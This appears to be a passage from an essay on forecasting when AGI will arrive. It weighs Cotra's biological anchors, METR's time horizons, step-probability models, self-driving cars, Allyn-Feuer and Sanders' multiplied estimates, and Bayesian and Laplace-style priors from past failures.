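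The hundredfold gap between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates shifts the forecast date by only ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months. In 2020 a graphics card costing about $700 could do roughly 10¹⁴ low-precision calculations per second, the kind AI programs mostly use. By that generous measure, Moravec's hardware forecast was about right and Kurzweil's was too early. But nobody could make such a card think like a person, so anyone who had read Moravec's hardware date as a date for AGI would have been wrong.

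### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy instead estimated the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. She focused on training because modern AI systems get their abilities from an expensive training run. She measured computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOPs.

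Her model compared the computation that training would require with the computation a developer could afford. For the first, she took several guesses from biology, her "anchors", and averaged them, weighting each by how plausible she found it. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI had to learn, from seconds to years. The largest was the total computation done by the brains of all animals throughout evolution. For the second, she used "effective compute", the number of FLOPs a developer could afford multiplied by an allowance for better algorithms, which get more out of each FLOP. Her median date for effective compute to reach the training requirement was in the early 2050s.

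In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her dates for transformative AI earlier, to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with even odds around 2040. She did so partly because AI had progressed faster than she expected, and partly because she was now forecasting a less demanding threshold. She now thought that AI could transform society once it had automated most AI research, without first mastering the rest of science.

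In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attributes the model's error mainly to its estimate of algorithmic progress. He draws on John Crox's comparison of the model, and Tom Davidson's later version of it, with measurements from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured gain was about 200%, a tripling. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

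Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 its successors could match it with a forty-fourth of the computation, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to a doubling every two and a half years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities she cared about. Later research suggested the opposite, that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier, where more easy improvements remain. Even a 16-month doubling would have been too slow, since tripling every year means doubling every seven or eight months. Cotra had said that she had studied this input least.

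A rough calculation shows why the growth rate mattered more than the anchors. Suppose transformative AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of GPT-3. Developers would reach that level in about 22 years (2042) if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 12 years (2032) if it grew 10.7-fold. Making the requirement ten times larger would add less than two years at the slower rate and about one at the faster. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the projected date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

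Alexander concludes that the method was good but that one bad number spoiled the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method itself was unsound. If a calculation has five uncertain inputs, each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is usually within a factor of five. But this fails if an input is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematode worms, which the reply considers irrelevant to how humans evolved. Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out and that dropping them barely changes the result, which supports the forecast date but gives little reason to include those anchors.

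Alexander passes on a criticism in *Open Thread 422* that seems more serious. To judge how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain, Cotra compared other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contained little information about AI in 2020.

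AGI hasn't arrived, so it is too early to call the 2050s date a failure, as both sides do. Alexander is comparing Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts, not with an outcome. The corrected model's 2030 date matches what many people in AI now expect, but that doesn't make it accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still expects AGI much later. So far, events have refuted only the growth rate. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn's criticism applies regardless of when AGI arrives. He argued that Cotra's model was probably overconfident because it used single values, instead of ranges, for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now commonly forecast.

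### METR's time horizons

Computing power is an input to AI, whereas METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs an AI model on them and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since it may finish in minutes. The horizon also depends on the success rate one demands. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% has only a half-hour horizon at 80%.

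In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In later estimates for recent models, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months in May 2026, using METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "roughly every four months".

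Alexander links the faster growth to models that spend more computation working through a problem before they answer. The recent rate is the better guide if that change was lasting, and the longer series is better if it was a one-off gain. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, though they tested it on costs, a short series makes a forecast less certain even if the trend hasn't changed. For a forecast four years ahead, the variance of the error is proportional to 4 + 16/2 = 12 with two years of data and to 4 + 16/7, or about 6.3, with seven, so the short series roughly doubles it.

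The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and a few successes or failures can change the estimate substantially. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or one month at the fastest rate, but a correction that mainly lowers the newest models' figures also makes the trend less steep.

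The table shows when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours), if it was exactly 16 hours in March 2026 and kept doubling at a constant rate.

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

To turn any of these into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to assume that the doubling continues, that success on self-contained tasks with clear scoring carries over to ordinary work, and that progress in software extends to other fields. A 50% success rate would also have to be good enough, or the horizons at higher success rates would have to grow just as fast. Even then, getting from that capability to AGI may take other steps.

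The forecaster also has to decide what length of task is enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a model that uses METR's horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", a system that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using for coding. According to Alexander, the group guessed that AI would begin to speed up its own development seriously at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, though the equivalent figure on METR's graph might be very different. Neither milestone is AGI, and the definitions of AGI from RAND and DeepMind don't specify a length of task. Choosing a year instead of a month makes the forecast date about ten months later at the fastest doubling time and about two years later at the slowest.

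## From enabling technology to finished breakthrough

A trend gives a date for AGI only if it measures what AGI needs. Engineers can make large, measurable gains on one necessary part, as Hiram Maxim did with his engine, while another part is still missing. Sceptics of early AGI dates have made this argument since the 1960s, often with the Moon as their example.

### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

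Hubert Dreyfus ended his 1965 RAND report on AI with the image of a man so "hypnotized by the moon" that he is climbing a tree to reach it. Each branch brings the man closer, and he thinks anyone who tells him to come down is against progress. But no tree is tall enough, and he would do more for his goal on the ground, discovering fire and the wheel. Dreyfus later credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who used the name "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as measurable progress toward the goal.

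Dreyfus was replying to the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had placed programs and people on a single continuum of intelligence. They admitted that programs were still at the low end but said nobody had found evidence of a hurdle further up. Dreyfus answered that an alchemist could have said the same. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and they spent centuries expecting to turn lead into gold too. Physicists eventually made gold from lead, but they had to change the atomic nucleus, which no chemical method can do.

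Early success is still some evidence, because the technologies that worked had early successes too. To dismiss it, a sceptic needs a reason to think the method will stop improving before it reaches the goal. Dreyfus offered one by dividing intelligent activity into four areas. He thought digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, but could manage complex formal problems such as chess only to a small extent, and informal activities such as understanding ordinary language not at all. Sixty years later, digital computers play chess better than any human and translate ordinary language well. Dreyfus was right that the programs of 1965 would stall, but he extended that judgement to every program a digital computer could run, much as Rutherford had extended his judgement of one way of splitting atoms to all of them.

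One early step from the same period did eventually lead to a breakthrough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the perceptron, a learning algorithm that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. *The New York Times* called it "the embryo" of a computer that would walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. By the time Rosenblatt died in 1971, most AI researchers preferred to write rules by hand. Today's language models are built from huge stacks of units like his. The newspaper was roughly right about the approach, at least for talking and writing, but machines that could do both took about sixty years to arrive. A critic who accused Rosenblatt of the first-step fallacy would have seemed right for most of that time.

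### Aeroplanes, rockets and an unknown distance

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, replaces the tree with an aeroplane. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to building balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the arrival, about a decade before he wrote (apparently in 2020), of an engine light enough for powered flight. Aeroplanes changed war, mail and trade, and he expects today's AI to change the world as much. But he compares human-level AI to reaching the Moon, which no aeroplane can do however much its makers improve it, so he thinks someone will have to invent the equivalent of a rocket.

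Brooks adds that AI forecasters are like rocket engineers who don't know how deep their planet's gravity well is. For planets of equal density, surface gravity rises in proportion to diameter, and he thinks that if the Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. Doubling the diameter also doubles escape velocity, from 11.2 to 22.4 km/s, which, by the rocket equation, squares the ratio of fueled to empty mass a rocket needs. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, about the best that hydrogen and oxygen allow, the ratio goes from about 13 to about 160. On a planet four times as wide as the Earth, it would be about 26,000. An engineer who didn't know the planet's size could therefore misjudge the ratio by a factor of thousands.

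Brooks concludes that human-level AI will be out of reach "for a long, long time", but if nobody knows how deep the well is, it may be shallow. He admits that he started with this belief and then found an analogy to fit it, so the analogy explains his view but isn't evidence for it. Taken literally, it also gives an earlier date than he is comfortable with. People landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wrights first flew, and 66 years after deep learning's breakthrough, around 2010, is 2076. Brooks says that forecasts of two, three or even seven decades make him uneasy. Work on rocketry also began before aeroplanes reached their limits, since Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in the year of the Wrights' first flight.

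In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that the Apollo engineers had an advantage over AI researchers. They had theories of gravity and of rockets, knew how far away the Moon was, and could calculate the effect of making an engine 25% bigger. Isaac Newton could in principle have checked their calculations. AI researchers have no comparable theory of why large language models work, how much better they can get or how far they are from general intelligence. Companies keep making the models bigger, and the models seem to be getting closer. Evans answers "Maybe, yes!" to the question of whether they will get there.

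That answer fits the premises better than Brooks's, because not knowing the distance undermines confident late dates as much as confident early ones. Evans also calls it a basic fallacy to argue that people must be wrong now because they were wrong before, though he thinks old mistakes are a reason to hesitate. He is less careful in choosing his example of an old mistake. He uses the "three to eight years" forecast that *Life* attributed to Minsky, which Minsky denied making.

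Evans says nobody can plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and draw a line from one to the other. METR's time horizons have since come close by measuring AI's abilities in a familiar unit, the time people take to do a task, but they don't show how far AI still has to go to match people. Even a good theory of intelligence might not let us predict when it will. Physicists knew roughly how hot a fusion plasma had to be, but their forecasts for fusion power were still decades too early.

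### Counting the steps

A simple model shows how much depends on the missing distance. Suppose AGI needs one more breakthrough, which has the same chance of arriving in any year and an average wait of 10 years. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is 1 − e^(−20/10), or 86%. Now suppose AGI needs several such breakthroughs, and researchers cannot start on one until they have made the one before. The chance of completing n steps in time is

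1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

where x is the number of years available divided by the average wait for each step. Here x is 2, and with four steps the chance is only 14%.

There may also be more than one route. If three groups work independently on three different four-step routes, the chance that at least one of them finishes within 20 years is 1 − 0.857³, or 37%.

| Steps remaining | Even odds after | Chance within 20 years, one route | Chance within 20 years, three routes |
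|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years | 86% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 17 years | 59% | 93% |
| 3 | 27 years | 32% | 69% |
| 4 | 37 years | 14% | 37% |
| 5 | 47 years | 5% | 15% |

All the rows assume the same average wait, which a forecaster could estimate, at least roughly, from the gaps between past breakthroughs. Nobody has a comparable way to count the remaining steps. Assuming that same wait, someone who is sure that one step remains would give AGI an 86% chance within 20 years on a single route, and someone who is sure that five remain would give it 5%. Both are overconfident unless they have a good reason for their count. A forecaster who thinks one, two, three, four and five steps are equally likely should put the chance at 40%.

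Real steps are less simple than this calculation assumes. If separate teams could work on all four at once, the chance of completing them all would be 0.865⁴, or 56%. The three routes may all depend on the same missing idea, in which case having three helps much less. Some steps also turn out to be unnecessary, as human-like rules of thumb did for Deep Blue.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of the argument because the parts worked long before anyone could sell the product. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none of them got further than about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's was the fastest. In November 2007 six finished a race through the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic laws and drive among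 other cars. Google hired some of the leading engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

The boldest promises about self-driving cars came after deep learning had improved machine vision. In 2016 Ford said that by 2021 it would have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers in a ride-hailing service. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but neither prediction came true.

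One reason was that rare events hardly show up in a demonstration. Suppose a car cannot handle 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, such as a flooded street or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and meets each kind once in a million miles on average. It will then meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average, and has an 88% chance of finishing a 132-mile race without meeting any. If engineers enable the car to handle 900 of these kinds, it will still meet one it cannot handle every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet that drives 50 million miles in three months would meet about 5,000 such situations.

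Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Its weekly paid rides grew from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and it now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Citing state data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, and that its cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive there.

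Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below one per 100 million.

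Unusual situations still cause trouble for Waymo's robotaxis. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some had passed school buses with their stop signs out, and paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were driving into flooded streets. Freeways have been the worst problem. Waymo launched freeway rides in California in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused them in May 2026 after cars had driven into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July.

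The repairs were not enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the only five markets that had them, but it still carries passengers on ordinary streets. A federal agency began investigating Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, Texas (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

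The people who promised driverless cars everywhere by about 2020 mistook good parts for a nearly finished product. But Waymo's cars descend from the vehicles in the desert races, so a critic who compared the 2005 race to climbing a tree would also have been wrong. The makers closed most of the gap with better software, more data and years of testing, which is mainly what Armstrong and Sotala call grind. The first public service came 15 years after the 2005 race and took about six more years to reach half a million rides a week. The system still involves people. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022, said in 2025 that remote staff are more involved than passengers might expect, so the companies have partly replaced the driver with people passengers can't see.

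The cars also learn very differently from people. The Transformer article says its writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence, or about 1,500 miles at 30 mph. Waymo's cars have driven about 180,000 times that distance and still misjudge roadworks, although teenagers bring some 16 years of experience of the world to their first lesson. If AGI has to learn unfamiliar tasks as quickly as a teenager does, the methods that produced a good taxi may not be enough.

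### Ten steps to 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* in a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Their definition requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor and is in large-scale use by 2043. Automating every driving job would not be enough on its own. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of each remaining step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results.

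| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
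| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result. They therefore invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and say it is difficult to get above 10%.

Most of the steps are still unresolved with 16 years to go, but events since 2023 bear on several of them. The algorithms have improved quickly, as the Olympiad gold medals showed. But even if both the algorithms and fast learning were now certain, multiplying the other probabilities in the table would give only 1.7%. Heavy investment has made the 46% for chips and electricity look too low, and robotaxis are modest evidence for the robotics step. California's freeway ban shows on a small scale how quickly a regulator can stop a machine that already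 works. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far. If those risks were spread evenly over the period, avoiding them until late 2026 would raise the chance of avoiding all three until 2043 from 60% to about 66%, and the overall estimate from 0.40% to 0.44%.

The third step, the cost of running the AI, matters most. Granting it along with the first two raises the estimated probability to 10%, six times the figure for granting the first two alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 10,000 times Ray Kurzweil's estimate and a million times Hans Moravec's. They also judged the hardware of 2023 to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve by no more than a hundredfold in 15 years. Better software would have to close the remaining gap of about a thousandfold. If Kurzweil's figure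 is right and AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, the gap disappears. Today's low prices for AI don't settle the question, because the step concerns the cost of a system that can do nearly every job, and no such system exists.

Allyn-Feuer offers his own record as a reason to trust his judgement. In 2016, when several large carmakers were promising Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within a set area, he predicted that nobody would commercialise them or come close by 2021. He counts this as correct, and he was right about the carmakers. But Waymo was already carrying the public in such cars near Phoenix in 2020, so on a strict reading his prediction was wrong.

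### Other routes and useful half-measures

The usual objection to multiplying the probabilities of each step is that a technology needs only one route to succeed. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that pessimists tend to pick one scenario and show that it is unlikely, when many others could produce the same result. Arthur C. Clarke made a similar complaint about sceptics of spaceflight in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). One of his examples was J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's arithmetic was sound, but he had assumed a very inefficient way to make the trip.

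Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who link to Gwern's essay in a footnote, reply that their steps are generic. "Algorithms for transformative AGI" covers any algorithm, and they insist only that AGI will run on electrically powered semiconductor chips. This is a fair answer for the algorithms but a weaker one for the second step, on learning speed. An AI that learned a trade slowly might still be enough if its makers could copy the skill to a million machines.

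Alternatives also have to be numerous to change the result much. If each of the five technical steps had a second, independent and equally likely way to succeed, the final figure would rise from 0.4% to 3.6%, nine times as high but still far below the 10% to 45% the contest's judges gave.

Correlation between the steps may be a bigger problem. A world with cheap, brilliant AI would have both the money and the engineering talent to build robots and power stations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this by assuming that such a world would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's, but readers can doubt that they allowed enough. Raising the probability of the robot step and of the chips and electricity step to 90% each would roughly triple their estimate, to 1.2%.

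Another reply comes from a reader's comment under Brooks's essay, which points out that there is only empty space on the way to the Moon, whereas partial successes in AI are useful in themselves. The reader prefers to compare AI to organic chemistry. People once thought that the molecules of life needed a vital force, but chemists learned to make them one compound at a time.

Revenue from intermediate products can fund the next step. Fusion researchers had almost nothing to sell without a working power plant, so their schedules depended on funding from Congress. Waymo can charge for rides in 15 markets while it works on freeway driving. In the step model, if extra money and people halved the average wait for each step from 10 years to five, the chance of completing four steps within 20 years would rise from 14% to 57%.

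But the same reader warns that useful intermediate products can also encourage people to keep extending an approach that may not reach the goal. A company that earns money from language models has good reason to spend it on better language models, even if AGI needs something else. That spending speeds up work on language models and may delay progress on other approaches.

AI may also do some of the research. If AI systems could do half the work on each step almost instantly, the average wait would again fall to five years. If they did a fifth of the work, it would fall to eight years, and the chance of completing four steps would be 24%. The work they cannot do limits the gain, so writing code quickly would not help much if a step mainly required a new idea or a slow experiment.

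### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

People in the AI industry now openly disagree about how many steps remain. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Yann LeCun's doubt that bigger language models will be enough. Transformer quotes him as calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and as saying that the field then has to go back to research, "just with big computers". The same article says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

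In March 2026 Sam Altman said he would bet that there is another architecture to find that would be as big a gain over the transformer as the transformer was over its predecessor. The transformer is the 2017 design behind today's language models. He suggested using AI to help look for the new one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling will not produce AGI, and contrasted it with Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman says only that there is probably a large improvement to find, and someone can believe that while still thinking AGI is possible without it.

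Scott Alexander accepts the sceptics' premise for the sake of argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Even if AGI needs a new paradigm, he argues, it could still be near. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a given time should be expected to last about as long again. If the present is equally likely to be any point in the gap between two breakthroughs, and t years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next arrives within r years is

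r / (t + r)

Alexander reasons that because nine years have passed since the transformer, there is a 50% chance of an equally large advance within the next nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. He points out that people who expect language models to become AGI think it will take about the same three to five years.

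The formula also allows for long waits, which he doesn't spell out. It gives a one-in-four chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than 27 years, and that the next on the scale of deep learning takes more than 48. His own list of landmarks includes a 43-year gap, between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. A forecaster who used the formula in 1976 would have expected the next breakthrough by 1985, with a 25% chance of it by 1979, and would have had to wait until 2010. The formula gave about a 21% chance to a wait that long, so the delay didn't refute it, but a forecast that gave only the earlier dates would have been very misleading.

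Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the rule implies, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects a new idea to produce results sooner. Developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because they had to scale up, and they now have the computers. These are good reasons to expect the next paradigm sooner, but they don't show that it will be the last one needed. The next advance as large as the transformer might still not produce AGI, in which case the second row of the step model applies instead of the first.

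Alexander also argues that a new paradigm may not cause much delay, whenever it is needed. AI companies have no reason to look hard for one while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from where it left off. That assumes one of those proposals will work, which is much of what the sceptics dispute. When the methods of the 1960s stalled, researchers did not find a replacement among existing proposals within months, although they had far fewer people and much weaker computers.

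Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten name continual learning as the missing piece. Developers train a language model and then freeze it, so it cannot permanently learn from the work it does afterwards. One commenter argues that a partial solution would be of little use, because a machine that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that people pick up in five or ten. Another thinks the obstacle is mostly economic, since companies that replace their models every few months have little reason to let each one keep learning. If so, continual learning could arrive soon after someone wants to pay for it. A third believes it needs a different kind of architecture, which would add at least one more step.

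## How much past failures should change the odds of a present forecast

Nobody knows how many steps remain before AGI, so people often judge its chances by past failures. Experts have wrongly predicted its arrival before, and researchers have worked on it since 1956 without success. Both facts can lower the odds, but probability theory limits by how much.

### When experts say "soon"

Bayes' rule shows how much an expert's forecast should change a probability. The listener starts with her prior, the probability she held before hearing the expert, and writes it as odds. She then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how often experts say "soon" when a technology is near, divided by how often they say it when it isn't.

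Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that experts say "soon" 90% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so hearing them say "soon" changes her odds to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. If experts said "soon" only 10% of the time when it was false, hearing it would raise her probability to 50%. If they said it equally often either way, her probability would stay at 10%.

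A record of false alarms can make experts' forecasts uninformative, but it doesn't make AGI less likely than the listener thought before hearing them. A forecast of "soon" would lower the odds only if experts said it more often when a technology was far off than when it was near. Wilbur Wright and Ernest Rutherford fit that pattern, since both were pessimistic shortly before a breakthrough. But if the pattern were general, a sceptic would also have to treat expert pessimism as a sign that AGI was close.

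The share of alarms that are false is easily confused with the false alarm rate, which is how often an alarm sounds when there is no fire. Suppose a building has a fire on 1 day in 10,000, and its alarm sounds for every fire but also on 1 in 100 days without one. About 99% of its alarms are false, yet each one raises the chance of a fire a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. He thinks people leave anyway because an alarm makes it socially safe to react. Leaving is also sensible, because it takes only a few minutes and a real fire could kill them.

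To estimate the rate of false alarms about AGI, we therefore have to count the quiet years as well as the failed forecasts. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky denies that there have been many separate waves of overconfident forecasts, citing Muehlhauser's finding that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. If leading researchers wrongly said "soon" in about a quarter of the years since 1956, the listener's 10% would rise to 29% instead of 14%. This estimate is very rough, because 17 years of optimism among a few founders may count as only one false alarm. The 90% is even less certain, because nobody has seen what experts say just before AGI arrives.

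More experts help only if they judge independently. Ten independent experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 10% to 86%. But AI researchers read the same papers and watch one another. Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, but only 10% did when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Excitement can spread the same way, so ten enthusiastic researchers may provide little more evidence than one.

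### Seventy years without success

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Her failed rolls teach her nothing about the next one, because she already knows the chance is 1 in 20. But nobody knows the yearly chance of AGI, so each year without it is a reason to think the chance is low.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of success after repeated failures. It treats every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the outset, and after n years of failure it gives the next year a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied this rule to the 64 years of AI research up to 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejected the result because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research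 and a 91% chance in the first ten.

Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible first-year chance, p. In his simplest version, the chance in the next year after n failed years is

1 / (1/p + n)

and the chance of success within the next r years is

r / (1/p + n + r − 1).

If the yearly chance of success starts at 1/100, it falls to 1/170 after 70 years without success, and the chance of success in the next decade falls from about 9% to about 6%.

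| First-year chance | Chance within a decade, at the start | Chance within a decade, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.99% | 0.93% |

Past failures change the forecast most for someone who began as an optimist. In this model, a sceptic who gives AGI less than a 1% chance in the next decade must have thought from the start that it would probably take about a thousand years, because 70 years of failure aren't enough to bring the odds that low. Davidson concludes that the record is mainly a reason to doubt very early dates.

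The first-year chance is the most important guess in the model. Davidson prefers a value between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, but he calls all his arguments for that range fairly weak. He must also choose when serious work on AGI began and how much each failed year should lower the odds. If each failed year counts double, which he also finds plausible, the 6% in the table falls to about 4%.

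Years are also a poor measure of effort, since the field has grown so much. Davidson assumes that the total amount of AI research ever done grows by about 11% a year. At that rate, the next seven years would contain more research than all previous years combined. When he counts each 1% increase in total research as one attempt, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest training run instead raises it to 15%, though that figure depends on forecasts of how much developers will spend, and partly on assuming that serious work began later.

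Davidson averages over these versions, allows some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. These figures use evidence up to the end of 2020. Adding the failure to build AGI by the end of 2025 lowers the 8% to 4.6%, mostly because 11 years are left instead of 16.

One commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's model, calls the model useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a probability to. That is a fair complaint about the label, but a first-year chance of 1/300 can be restated as a 25% chance of success within the first century of work, which people can sensibly debate. Davidson also tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, its yearly chances were within about a factor of two of the simple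 model's, provided that the forecaster didn't know how many steps were left.

The model also ignores what AI systems can do, which is a bigger limitation. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on how much effort was spent and whether AGI exists. Anyone who knows more should adjust the result. For example, an expert announcement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the 6% to about 8%. But if the expert is excited mainly because computing power is growing, a forecaster who already counts attempts by computing power would be using the same evidence twice.

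### Which past cases to count

If someone predicts AGI within twenty years, the success rate of similar past predictions depends on which ones we choose for comparison. Every forecast of commercial fusion power within twenty years that has come due was wrong, while everyone who said between 1885 and 1900 that people would fly aeroplanes within twenty years was right. In Kahn and Wiener's list, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true.

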